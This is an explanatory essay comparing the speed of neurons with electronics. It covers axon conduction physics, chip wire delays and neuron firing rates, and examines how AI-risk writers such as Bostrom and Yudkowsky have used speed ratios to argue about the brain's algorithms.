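# Speed and precision of neurons compared with electronics, and what the gap says about the brain's algorithms

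## What is being compared, and what "near the limit" can mean

Brains and computer chips both process information by passing signals among very large numbers of small parts, but these work at very different speeds. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and a nerve cell sends at most a few hundred to a thousand signals per second. Signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and a chip takes billions of steps per second. The comparison goes back at least to John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). In recent decades, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that machines could think far faster than people. Some have also taken the slowness of nerve cells as a hint that the brain's methods of computing are poor.

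### The parts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals push its voltage past a threshold, sends out one of its own. This outgoing signal, called a spike or action potential, is an all-or-nothing voltage pulse that lasts about a millisecond. It travels down the axon, a thin fibre that may end a fraction of a millimetre away or, in the nerves that serve the feet, about a metre away.

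A spike is rebuilt at each stretch of membrane as it travels along the axon, unlike a current running through a wire. Channels in the membrane open and let ions (charged atoms) through, which changes the voltage across the membrane and opens the next channels along. *Faster, Smaller, Better*, in Scientific American, likens this process to falling dominoes. Rebuilding the pulse at every stretch takes time. Some axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps in it. In these axons, the spike in effect jumps from gap to gap. It reaches the far end much sooner, as The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous but how long does it really take to think* explains.

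At that far end, the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike usually acts by making the synapse release a chemical, which nudges the receiving cell's voltage up or down. But often a spike arrives and the synapse releases nothing. The chance that it releases something is called its release probability, and this unreliability is one reason people call neurons noisy. Noise limits precision, which is how finely a signal or stored value can be told apart from nearby values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron.

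The basic part of a chip is the transistor, a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can pass between two others. Engineers combine a few transistors into a gate, which computes something simple such as "on if both inputs are on", and combine gates into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. Metal wires carry the voltages from gate to gate. In most digital chips, a regular electrical beat called the clock sets the pace. Signals have to settle before the next beat, when the circuit stores the results and starts the next step. A clock rate of 2 gigahertz (GHz) means two billion beats per second, so each step lasts half a nanosecond.

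The brain has no clock like a chip's. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces in a second, while a chip's clock rate counts steps whether or not any particular transistor switches. Dividing one rate by the other assumes that a spike and a clock step are comparable units, and this assumption should be questioned more than it usually is.

### Latency and throughput

Suppose a motorcycle carries one passenger to a town in one hour, and a coach carries fifty there in two. The motorcycle has lower latency, which is the time from the start of a job to its end. The coach has higher throughput, which is the amount of work completed per unit of time, because it moves 25 passengers per hour of travel and the motorcycle moves one. The motorcycle is better for getting a doctor to a patient, while coaches are better for emptying the town before a flood. Each additional coach raises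 the throughput by another 25 passengers per hour, but the trip still takes two hours.

Computations differ in the same way. Some split into many pieces that can run side by side, while others consist of steps that each need the result of the previous one. The number of such dependent steps is the computation's serial depth. Slow parts delay a computation most when its serial depth is large, because adding more parts cannot reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence.

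The popular ratios between neurons and electronics compare latency, meaning how long one step takes or how long a signal needs to travel one metre. They leave out how many steps happen at once. Jacob Cannell, in his essay *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that the average synapse has about one event every two seconds. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses produce about 85 trillion events per second. A 2 GHz processor that did exactly one operation per clock step would do 2 billion per second, about 40,000 times fewer. Real chips do many operations per step, and a synaptic event is not equivalent to a chip operation, so these counts don't show which machine does more. They do show that a machine with slower steps can have higher throughput.

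Estimates of how large a computer would have to be to match a brain mostly use throughput. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy measured computing power in floating point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) likewise compared estimates of the brain's total processing power with what hardware could deliver. It is consistent to hold both that neurons are millions of times slower than transistors and that a whole brain matched the best supercomputers until recently.

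### The headline ratios and who has used them

In its usual form the comparison has two parts. Light covers 3×10^8 metres per second and a fast axon about 100, so

3×10^8 ÷ 100 = 3×10^6, a factor of 3 million.

A microprocessor might run at 2 GHz and a neuron might fire at a peak of 200 hertz (Hz, times per second), so

2×10^9 ÷ 200 = 10^7, a factor of 10 million, or seven orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

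Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential early use of this comparison in writing on AI risk, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He put the fastest axons at 150 metres per second and the energy of a synaptic event at more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum. He concluded that physics would allow a brain that ran a million times faster than a human one, without shrinking it, cooling it or using exotic kinds of computing. A mind at that speed would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds of outside time, and a millennium in under nine hours. Yudkowsky was concerned with what such a mind could do to the world before anybody reacted. He was describing the same mind run faster, and his conclusion does not depend on any flaw in how people think.

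Nick Bostrom gave the figures their best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The passage lists ten advantages that Bostrom expected digital minds to have, five in hardware and five in software, starting with the comparison of 200 Hz with 2 GHz. Bostrom inferred from this comparison that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains therefore have to rely on massive parallelism, and many useful algorithms do not parallelise well.

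Bostrom's second item compares axons, at 120 metres per second, with light, and he uses the comparison to derive a limit on size. If any two points in a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way. An axon signal travels 0.6 metres in that time, and a sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For electronics Bostrom gave 6.1×10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude larger. That figure is sound for a signal at about 70 per cent of the speed of light; at full light speed the volume would be nearly three times as large. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the eighteen orders of magnitude are just the speed ratio of about 1.75 million, cubed, and add nothing to the speed comparison.

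In a less often quoted sentence from the same passage, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain's computational power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, though the top supercomputers were entering the range of plausible estimates of the brain's power. Hardware has improved since then. Still, he described a ten-million-fold gap in latency and a rough tie in throughput within about a page of each other, and saw no conflict between them.

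The most recent prominent version comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. On the supplement's page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire a hundred times per second, a difference of at least 10 million times. They argue that even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one spike, a machine would still be 10,000 times faster.

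They use the thousand as an allowance for serial depth, not as an estimate of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. It covers the effect of a spike along its route. It does not cover the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, about which they say only that they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switchings in series. They use the transistor as a lower bound on what physics permits, since if a device switches a billion times per second, physics must allow at least that speed. This is hard to fault as an argument about what is possible, but it is much less informative about how fast any machine that someone has actually built will think, which also depends on how many transistors the job needs and how quickly data can reach them.

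These writers do not quite agree on the inputs. Cannell uses an upper firing rate of about 1,000 Hz, ten times the figure in the 2025 book. He also assumes a 1 GHz clock and wires that carry signals at half the speed of light.

| Source | Fastest axon | Firing rate | Electronics | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | 150 m/s | 200 Hz | none stated | a brain 1 million times faster is possible |
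| Bostrom (2014) | 120 m/s | 200 Hz | 3×10^8 m/s; 2 GHz | 2.5 million for signals; 10 million for steps |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | none stated | 100 Hz | billions of switchings per second | 10 million or more, cut to 10,000 |
| *Brain Efficiency* | 100 m/s | 1,000 Hz | half of light speed; 1 GHz | about 1 million for both |

A factor of ten either way in the ratio hardly matters for deciding whether electronics is faster, but it matters more for estimating how much faster a mind could run.

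### Three claims about limits

"The brain is nowhere near the limit" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

The claim that the brain is far from the limit can mean that its hardware is far from the absolute limits that physics sets for any device. For signal speed that limit is the speed of light, and nobody in this debate disputes that an axon at 100 metres per second reaches one three-millionth of it. But a device can be far from one physical limit and close to another. The main limit on energy is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Yudkowsky thought the brain wasteful of energy by a factor of more than a million, whereas Cannell argues that it is within roughly a factor of ten of what physics allows for a machine of its size. The claim can therefore be checked only if it specifies a quantity, such as speed or energy.

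It can also mean that the hardware is far from the best that living tissue could do. The standard here is a constrained optimum, the best design possible with the given materials, energy, space and method of construction. A timber bridge may be as good as any timber bridge can be and still carry less than a steel one. In the brain, thinner axons would save space and energy, but according to Scientific American, axons are already nearly as thin as they can usefully be, because ion channels open and close at random and in a thinner fibre that randomness would set off too many false spikes. Faster axons also need more space. BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity* records that in monkeys the fastest axons conduct about 400 times faster than the slowest and take up about 40,000 times the volume for the same length. A brain made entirely of fast axons would have room for far fewer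 of them.

This shows that a design can be millions of times slower than light and still have little room to improve in its own material, though it doesn't prove that brains are optimal overall under their constraints. Whether the brain is near the limit also depends on which constraints we hold fixed. In defending the slow brain, Cannell fixes the power budget and argues that with so few watts, a huge, slow memory beats a small, fast one. That argument would apply to silicon as much as to tissue.

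Another claim is that the brain's algorithm is far from the best possible. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and its quality is separate from the speed of the parts that carry it out. For example, a clerk searching an alphabetical list of a million names can open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 looks, or 20 seconds at one look per second. A machine that reads from the top at 10,000 names per second may need 100 seconds. The machine can take longer even though its parts are 10,000 times faster, because its algorithm is worse. Algorithmic headroom is how much less computation or data a better algorithm would need for the same performance.

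Measuring how much the brain's algorithms could be improved is much harder than measuring how fast an axon carries a spike. To say how far the brain's way of recognising a face falls short of the best way, we would need to know what the brain does and what the best way is, and for most of what brains do we know neither. Cannell separates six kinds of efficiency: energy, space, speed, the size and number of steps of the circuits for basic tasks, the data needed for learning, and the suitability of the learned software to important tasks. He says he does not directly address the last. A conclusion about the brain's energy use or signal speed does not settle how good its software is unless some further premise connects them.

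Yudkowsky has proposed such a premise, that the process that built such slow and noisy parts is unlikely to have done much better with the algorithms that run on them. The question is whether, and how strongly, the gap between neurons and the limits of physics suggests that the brain's algorithms are far from the best possible.

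## How fast signals travel along axons and along wires

The factor of 3 million between light and a fast axon is a ratio of top speeds. Most axons in a human brain carry spikes at far less than 100 metres per second, and signals in a chip's wiring travel at far less than the speed of light. Both are slower for much the same reason. A voltage advances along an axon or a thin wire only as fast as current can flow through a resistance and charge the next stretch.

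### How a spike moves

An axon's membrane is a film of fat with salty liquid on both sides, so it acts as a capacitor. Charge has to build up on it before its voltage changes. At rest, the inside of the axon is about 65 millivolts below the outside. The membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that open once the voltage rises past a threshold. Sodium ions are much more plentiful outside the axon than inside.

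When a spike arrives at a patch of membrane, the sodium channels there open and positively charged sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. The patch is now positive compared with the resting axon ahead of it, so current flows forward through the axon's interior and charges the next patch. When that patch reaches the threshold, its channels open and the cycle repeats. Only the rising front of the spike drives it forward, as Faisal and Laughlin explain in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007). Behind the peak, potassium channels open, positive ions flow out, and the membrane returns to rest.

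Most of the delay comes from charging the membrane. In *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, Hartline and Colman (2007) single out the resistance of the axon's interior, which limits how much current flows forward, and the capacitance of the membrane, which determines how much charge that current has to deliver. The smaller the product of the two, the sooner the next patch of membrane reaches its threshold. A thicker axon has less internal resistance, and myelin reduces the capacitance.

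Myelin consists of many layers of membrane that a supporting cell wraps around the axon. The layers hold the charges inside and outside the fibre further apart, so a given change in voltage needs much less charge. They also stop current from leaking out. The gaps in the wrapping, called nodes of Ranvier, are dense with sodium channels. Current that enters at one node charges the wrapped stretch quickly and with few ions, which leaves most of the current to charge the next node. No channels have to open in between, so the spike seems to jump from node to node, but this still takes time because current has to spread along the wrapped stretch and bring the next node to threshold.

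### What speed costs in thickness

In a bare axon, speed grows with the square root of diameter. This follows from the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the giant axon of the squid. Crotty, Sangrey and Levy (2006), in *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity*, use it in this form:

(d ÷ 4R) × ∂²V/∂x² = C × ∂V/∂t + I

Here d is the axon's diameter, R the resistivity of its interior, V the voltage, C the capacitance of a unit area of membrane, and I the current that ions carry through that area. If a spike keeps its shape and moves at a constant speed v, the voltage changes with distance as it does with time, except for a factor of v, and the left-hand side becomes (d ÷ 4Rv²) × ∂²V/∂t². The right-hand side does not depend on the diameter. Two axons with the same membrane and interior can therefore carry the same spike only if d ÷ v² is equal in both,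 so v is proportional to the square root of d.

With myelin, speed grows roughly in proportion to diameter. Hartline and Colman point out that thicker axons have proportionally more layers of myelin, so a fibre twice as thick has a sheath twice as thick. Its capacitance per unit of length stays the same, because that depends only on the ratio of the sheath's outer to inner width, but its resistance falls to a quarter. Charge therefore spreads twice as far along the fibre in a given time. If the nodes are also twice as far apart, the spike covers twice the distance in each jump in the same time.

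The two laws put very different prices on speed:

- With myelin, doubling the speed takes twice the diameter and 4 times the cross-section.
- Without myelin, doubling the speed takes 4 times the diameter and 16 times the cross-section.

### Speeds that experimenters have measured

The fastest recorded myelinated axons in vertebrates conduct at about 100 metres per second, according to Hartline and Colman. Fibres 120 micrometres thick in penaeid shrimps are faster, at more than 200 metres per second. BioNumbers' *Impulse conduction velocity, fastest known in the invertebrate (and vertebrate) system* gives a range of 90 to 210 metres per second for the Kuruma shrimp.

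Xu and Terakawa (1999), in *Fenestration nodes and the wide submyelinic space*, explain how the shrimps' nerve fibres conduct signals so fast. Their axons are usually an eighth to a tenth as wide as the whole fibre. The wide space between the axon and the myelin is full of a gel that conducts about as well as sea water. Current leaves the axon easily, stays inside the myelin, and runs forward through the gel, so the fibre has the low resistance of a giant axon without containing one. The nodes of the largest fibres are 3 to more than 10 millimetres apart. The sodium channels are also unusually quick, reaching their peak current in as little as 100 microseconds, compared with about 150 in the frog and 180 in the rabbit at the same temperature.

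Even so, the shrimp's record owes a lot to the thickness of its fibre. Xu and Terakawa extrapolate the measured relation between speed and diameter in mammals to a fibre 100 micrometres thick, and get 600 metres per second at body temperature. Nobody has found a mammalian fibre that thick, and speed may not stay proportional to diameter that far. If it does, 100 metres per second is not the upper limit for living tissue, and a mammal could have faster nerves if each fibre were 100 micrometres thick, with ten thousand times the cross-section of a 1-micrometre fibre.

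Signals are much slower inside the human brain. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, timed them in 74 people with epilepsy, aged 4 to 51, whose doctors had laid electrodes on the surface of their brains to plan surgery. The doctors sent ten brief pulses of current through a pair of neighbouring electrodes and recorded the response elsewhere on the surface. For pairs of sites connected by known bundles of fibres, the researchers calculated the speed by dividing the length of the bundle by the delay to the first negative peak in the response.

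Signals travelled along the long bundles at about 3 to 6 metres per second in adults and about 1.5 to 3 in children aged 6 to 13. The delay kept shrinking until after the age of 30, when it levelled off at around 25 milliseconds. In short fibres linking neighbouring folds of the cortex, signals reached 2 to 3 metres per second at most.

These figures somewhat understate the speed of the axons. The peak comes from the neurons at the receiving end, so the delay includes the time their synapses take to respond. If that accounted for 5 of the 25 milliseconds, a measured speed of 5 metres per second would correspond to 6.25 in the axons. The method is also better at measuring typical speeds than the fastest ones, because the electrical pulse obscured the first 9 milliseconds of each recording. Over a route of 10 centimetres, that would hide any response that travelled faster than about 11 metres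 per second.

The anatomy of axons is also consistent with speeds of 3 to 6 metres per second. Van Blooijs and colleagues note that axons in the human brain range from 0.16 to 9 micrometres in diameter, and that the skull has room for only a few of the large ones. The relation Xu and Terakawa use for mammals gives a speed of about 6 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. By that rule, myelinated fibres 0.5 to 1 micrometre thick conduct at 3 to 6 metres per second, while the thickest axons should exceed 50. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, by the engineers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, gives a similar rough estimate of about 10 metres per second for myelinated fibres in the brain and about 1 for bare ones, with a signal crossing the brain in 10 to 20 milliseconds.

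The thinnest unmyelinated axons are slower still. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* (2025), a mouse study, cites about 0.2 metres per second for those in the cortex. At that speed, a spike takes 5 milliseconds to travel one millimetre. *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* (2025) reports an average of 0.65 metres per second across 398 axons in the mouse retina, where axons also lack myelin. These were measured below body temperature.

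Comparisons with wires that use 100 or 120 metres per second for axons overstate how fast signals travel in the brain. Those are the speeds of the fastest nerves in the body, and a signal between two areas of the cortex travels about twenty times slower.

### Why brains do not use faster or thinner axons

Space is the most obvious obstacle to faster axons. Faisal and Laughlin cite up to 4 kilometres of axon in each cubic millimetre of the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. At their average diameter of 0.3 micrometres, 4 kilometres of these local branches fill about 28% of the tissue. Most of them have no myelin, so doubling their speed would take 16 times the volume, or about 4.5 cubic millimetres of axon for every cubic millimetre of present cortex.

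The brain could grow to make room for thicker axons, but signals would then have further to travel. Cochrane and colleagues consider a brain that quadruples its volume to double the speed of its axons. Its radius grows by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four, so signals cross it in only about a fifth less time. Even this overstates the gain, because axons in a larger brain must also be longer, which takes up more room. In a brain made only of myelinated axons, doubling every axon's diameter would double both signal speed and the brain's width, so crossing it would take just as long. With unmyelinated axons, crossing the larger brain would take longer. Real brains are only partly axon, so thickening the axons does reduce crossing time, up to a point.

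Faster axons also use more energy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises its speed by only about 40 per cent, as the square-root law predicts. Doubling the speed would then take four times the energy. The ratio is similar in Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin's chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?*, which notes that axons of all widths contain about the same concentration of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. An axon of twice the diameter therefore has four times the energy supply and, if it has myelin, about twice the speed. Thick axons also tend to fire more often, so speed does not account for all of the extra energy.

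Brains cannot save room by using much thinner axons, because thermal motion makes ion channels open and shut at random. These random flips average out across the thousands of channels in a thick axon, but a thin axon has fewer channels, and each has more influence because the current it lets in drains away less easily along a narrow, highly resistive tube.

Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated bare axons with about 60 sodium channels per square micrometre of membrane. At that density, an axon 0.1 micrometres thick has only about 19 channels per micrometre of length. In thinner axons, a single channel that happened to stay open long enough could set off a spike, and the simulated axons produced more than five false spikes per second. Doubling or halving the channel density made little difference. The thinnest known axons are also about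 0.1 micrometres thick.

Faisal and Laughlin then extended the work with John White in a 2005 paper, which the news item *Axon size matters* describes. They modelled axons from rat cortex and from squid, and in both the rate of false spikes rose exponentially as the axon got thinner. In a 2007 paper, Faisal and Laughlin put the lower limit on axon size at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, but Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The figures probably differ because noise builds up gradually before communication fails, and the limit depends on how much noise is considered too much.

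In the 2007 simulations, false spikes appeared about once per second in an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, which is about the average for one large class of fibres in the cerebellum. The spread in the timing of real spikes grew from 0.38 milliseconds where they started to about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, and the information in each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Less than 1 per cent of spikes were lost, even in axons 0.1 micrometres thick, and axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

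All of this comes from models, because axons this fine are very hard to record from. The case is still good, because the same limit appears with two different kinds of channel at two very different temperatures, and it matches the thinnest axons that anatomists find. The limit applies only to spikes that depend on ion channels of this kind, and a different way of sending signals would have a different limit.

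### The squid axon and its optimum

The squid's giant axon, which triggers its escape jet, is about half a millimetre thick and has no myelin. It is an unusually clear test of how well evolution tunes a design. In 1975 Hodgkin proposed that the axon has the density of sodium channels that makes spikes travel fastest. More channels let in more current, which speeds up the spike. But each channel has charged parts that shift as it opens, and shifting them absorbs charge, just as the membrane's capacitance does. Past a certain density, extra channels should slow the spike down.

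Sangrey, Friesen and Levy tested this idea in 2004 by varying the density in models of the axon. According to Crotty and colleagues' summary, Hodgkin's prediction was off from the real density by a factor of two in a simple model, and by a factor of more than four in a model that treated the shifting charge more realistically.

The squid loses little speed by being far from the best channel density, because speed changes little with density near its peak. Crotty and colleagues worked out which combinations of channel density and diameter give the axon's real speed of 21.2 metres per second. The real axon is 476 micrometres thick and has a peak sodium conductance, which stands in for channel density, of roughly 130 millisiemens per square centimetre. At about 300 millisiemens per square centimetre, an axon of only 380 micrometres would be just as fast. By the square-root law, the real axon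 with that higher density would be √(476 ÷ 380) times as fast as it is now, a gain of about 12 per cent.

In exchange, it may save energy. Crotty and colleagues held the speed fixed and calculated that the spike's rising phase uses the least energy at 170 millisiemens and 407 micrometres. The real axon comes within about 10 per cent of that minimum. This is decent evidence of tuning, but it depends on counting only the rising phase. The energy of the whole spike has no such minimum and rises as channels get denser. About two thirds of it goes to flows of sodium and potassium that cancel each other out. The theory that includes energy also came after the theory based on speed alone had failed.

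On any of these measures, the squid's axon is close to the best that a bare axon with its channels can do, but it carries signals 14 million times slower than light and is far from the best axon that animals have. By the mammalian rule of 6 metres per second for each micrometre, a myelinated fibre at body temperature would match its speed with a thickness of only 3.5 micrometres and about one eighteen-thousandth of the cross-section. Nobody has reported myelin in a mollusc. Evolution seems to have adjusted the squid's channels and diameter quite well without producing the myelin that would have made most of that thickness unnecessary.

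### Wires on a chip

The electronic side of the comparison needs correcting too. A wire on a chip is a thin strip of metal, usually copper, with insulation and other wires packed closely around it. It has a resistance along its length and a capacitance to its neighbours. Before the far end can register a change, the gate that drives the wire has to charge the whole of it through that resistance. For a wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length, the far end reaches half its final voltage after about

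0.38 × r × c × L².

The delay grows with the square of the wire's length because doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the same law in the 1850s for undersea telegraph cables.

A copper wire about 0.1 micrometres wide and a little under twice as tall has a resistance of about 1 ohm per micrometre. Assuming a reasonable capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, the calculated delay along 1 millimetre of this wire is 76 picoseconds, an effective speed of 13 million metres per second, or about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Along 1 centimetre, the delay is 7.6 nanoseconds and the effective speed is ten times lower. The finest wires in recent chips are slower because they have much more resistance, while the thick wires in a chip's upper layers are faster.

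Engineers keep delay from growing with the square of a wire's length by cutting the wire into short stretches and placing a repeater between them, a gate that takes in the weakened signal and sends out a fresh one. Ten stretches of 1 millimetre take 760 picoseconds in total, while an unbroken centimetre takes 7,600. Each repeater adds its own delay, so adding more eventually stops helping. If each adds 20 picoseconds, the best number for a centimetre is about 20, and the total delay is about 0.8 nanoseconds. At that spacing, delay grows in proportion to length, and the signal travels at about 13 million metres per second. A real wire would be somewhat slower, because this calculation leaves out the extra time each repeater takes to charge the next stretch. Even at the calculated speed, a signal covers only about 6 millimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, which is less than the width of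 a large chip.

A node of Ranvier does the same job as a repeater, and in both axons and wires, faster signals require thicker lines. Doubling a wire's width and height, and the gaps around it, leaves its capacitance per unit of length about the same and cuts its resistance to a quarter. Once the repeaters are respaced to suit, the signal travels twice as fast through a wire with four times the cross-section, the same ratio as in a myelinated axon. Because fast lines take up so much space, chips and brains have room for only a limited number of them.

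The difference in speed comes mainly from the materials and the switches. In the model of Crotty and colleagues, the fluid inside the squid's axon has a resistivity of about 35 ohm-centimetres, about 20 million times that of copper. Even in the shrimp, a sodium channel takes on the order of 100 microseconds to pass its peak current, while a logic gate switches in picoseconds.

In wide conductors, such as cables and the traces on a circuit board, resistance matters so little that the signal travels as a wave, at roughly half the speed of light or somewhat more. Cannell's assumption of half light speed therefore suits the connections between chips better than the thin wires inside them. In optical fibre, glass slows light to about 200 million metres per second.

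### The ratio with both sides corrected

The table gives the time each kind of line would take to carry a signal 10 centimetres, about the distance between far-apart regions of a human brain.

| Line | Speed | Time for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bare axon, mouse cortex | 0.2 m/s | 500 ms |
| Long bundles, adult human brain | 5 m/s | 20 ms |
| Fastest vertebrate axons | 100 m/s | 1 ms |
| Fastest shrimp axons | 200 m/s | 0.5 ms |
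| Chip wire with repeaters (calculated) | 1.3×10^7 m/s | 8 ns |
| Optical fibre | 2×10^8 m/s | 0.5 ns |

For long connections, the fair comparison is between the brain's 5 metres per second and optical fibre:

2×10^8 ÷ 5 = 4×10^7, a factor of 40 million.

For wiring inside a chip it is

1.3×10^7 ÷ 5 = 2.6×10^6, a factor of 2.6 million.

The second result is close to the familiar 3 million only because two errors cancel. Typical axons in the brain are about twenty times slower than the headline speed, and signals in this chip wire are about twenty times slower than light. For a centimetre of the same wire without repeaters, the factor would be about 260,000.

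Delay also depends on distance, and large computers are much bigger than brains. A signal takes about 500 nanoseconds to travel through fibre between two machines 100 metres apart in a data centre, and 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. The fibre carries signals 40 million times faster than the axons do, but over 1,000 times the distance, so the delay is only 40,000 times shorter.

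## How often neurons fire and how fast chips switch

Conduction accounts for only part of the delay in a brain. When a spike reaches the next neuron, that neuron still has to build up enough voltage to fire, and after firing it needs time to recover. The popular comparison summarizes these delays as a peak firing rate of 200 Hz and sets it against a chip's clock rate of 2 GHz. Neither number is a good measure of how fast the parts work. Some neurons fire at 1,000 Hz, while the average neuron in the human cortex fires at roughly 0.2 Hz. The transistors in a 2 GHz chip can switch much faster than its clock ticks.

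### What limits the firing rate

The sodium channels that produce a spike also determine how soon the next one can follow. Within a fraction of a millisecond of opening, part of the channel swings into its own pore and plugs it. This process, called inactivation, helps to end the spike. A plugged channel cannot open again until the membrane has spent some time near its resting voltage. Until enough channels have recovered, no input, however strong, can make the neuron fire. This absolute refractory period lasts about a millisecond in many neurons. For a few milliseconds afterwards, the neuron needs a stronger input than usual to fire, because some sodium channels are still plugged and open potassium channels are letting positive charge out.

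A neuron's maximum firing rate is one divided by the shortest possible interval between its spikes. An interval of 1 millisecond gives 1,000 Hz, and 5 milliseconds gives Bostrom's 200 Hz.

Short spikes help a neuron fire fast because they take up less of each interval and give the sodium channels less time to inactivate. The shortest known spikes in mammals come from mossy fibres, axons that carry signals from the spinal cord and brainstem into the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrafast action potentials mediate kilohertz signaling at a central synapse*, recorded directly from the swollen endings of these fibres in slices of mouse brain. The spikes lasted 107 microseconds, measured at half their height. When the researchers blocked two families of fast potassium channels, which bring the voltage back down,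 the spikes lengthened to about a millisecond.

They then stimulated the axons at rates from 250 to 2,000 Hz. On average, the endings could fire 11 spikes in a row without failure at up to 1,000 Hz, and one managed 1,600 Hz. When the researchers drove an ending with 20 spike-like pulses at 1,000 Hz, the cell across the synapse responded throughout. In one example, the ending released about one packet of transmitter every millisecond. Delvendahl (2017), whose thesis *Mechanismen der synaptischen Übertragung an der zerebellären Moosfaser-Körnerzell-Synapse* reprints this study, adds that many neurons can fire continuously at more than 100 Hz.

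These were bursts of 10 or 20 milliseconds in a slice, but similar bursts occur in living animals. In *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013) recorded granule cells, which receive the mossy fibres' signals, in awake rabbits and mice. A touch or other sensory stimulus could set off bursts of tens of spikes at more than 800 Hz.

The fastest common neurons in the cortex are the fast-spiking cells, which inhibit their neighbours. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded 92 of them in tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They injected half-second steps of increasing current until the spikes shrank below 30 millivolts, a sign that too many sodium channels had stopped recovering. They did the same with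 cells from monkeys and mice. The table gives each group's averages.

| Fast-spiking cells | Spike width | Highest rate over half a second | Highest rate between two spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, mostly temporal | 0.27 ms | 338 Hz | 453 Hz |
| Monkey, frontal and temporal cortex | 0.26 ms | 450 Hz | 611 Hz |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 0.29 ms | 415 Hz | 582 Hz |
| Mouse, entorhinal cortex | 0.39 ms | 215 Hz | 342 Hz |

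Among the human cells, those with spikes 0.1 milliseconds shorter had maximum firing rates about 175 Hz higher on average. But spike width can't fully explain how fast cells fire, because monkey cells fired about a third faster than human cells with spikes of the same width. Epilepsy might have slowed the human cells. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between tissue from patients with and without epilepsy, but they had only 13 cells from patients without it.

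Even at these rates, neurons spend most of the interval between spikes recovering. At 453 Hz, spikes are 2.2 milliseconds apart, about eight times the width of a human fast-spiking cell's spike. In the mossy fibres, the interval at 1,000 Hz is about nine times the spike's width. To fire much faster than 1,000 Hz, neurons would therefore need both shorter spikes and channels that recover faster.

### How often neurons actually fire

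Neurons seldom fire near their maximum rate. Wang and colleagues found that probable fast-spiking cells in an awake monkey staring at a target exceeded 542 Hz in only about 1 per cent of their intervals. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* collects three sets of recordings from fast-spiking cells in another part of the macaque brain, and their average rates at rest were only 9 to 13 Hz.

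Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they connect to. *The cerebellar mossy fiber synapse as a model for high-frequency transmission* (Delvendahl and Hallermann, 2016) puts their average rate at a few hertz, although some types reach 300 Hz within a burst. Pyramidal cells also have trouble following sustained fast input. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, human pyramidal cells reliably followed pulses at 20 Hz, but at 50 or 100 Hz their firing soon dropped to about the level it had reached at 20 Hz. Fast-spiking cells kept up with every frequency. Inhibition from other cells explained only part of the drop, since the pyramidal cells still fell behind when the researchers blocked that inhibition.

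Even a few hertz is probably too high for the average cortical neuron. Researchers using electrodes find neurons by their spikes, so they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. AI Impacts estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons are quiet enough to be missed, so rates from these recordings may be ten times too high.

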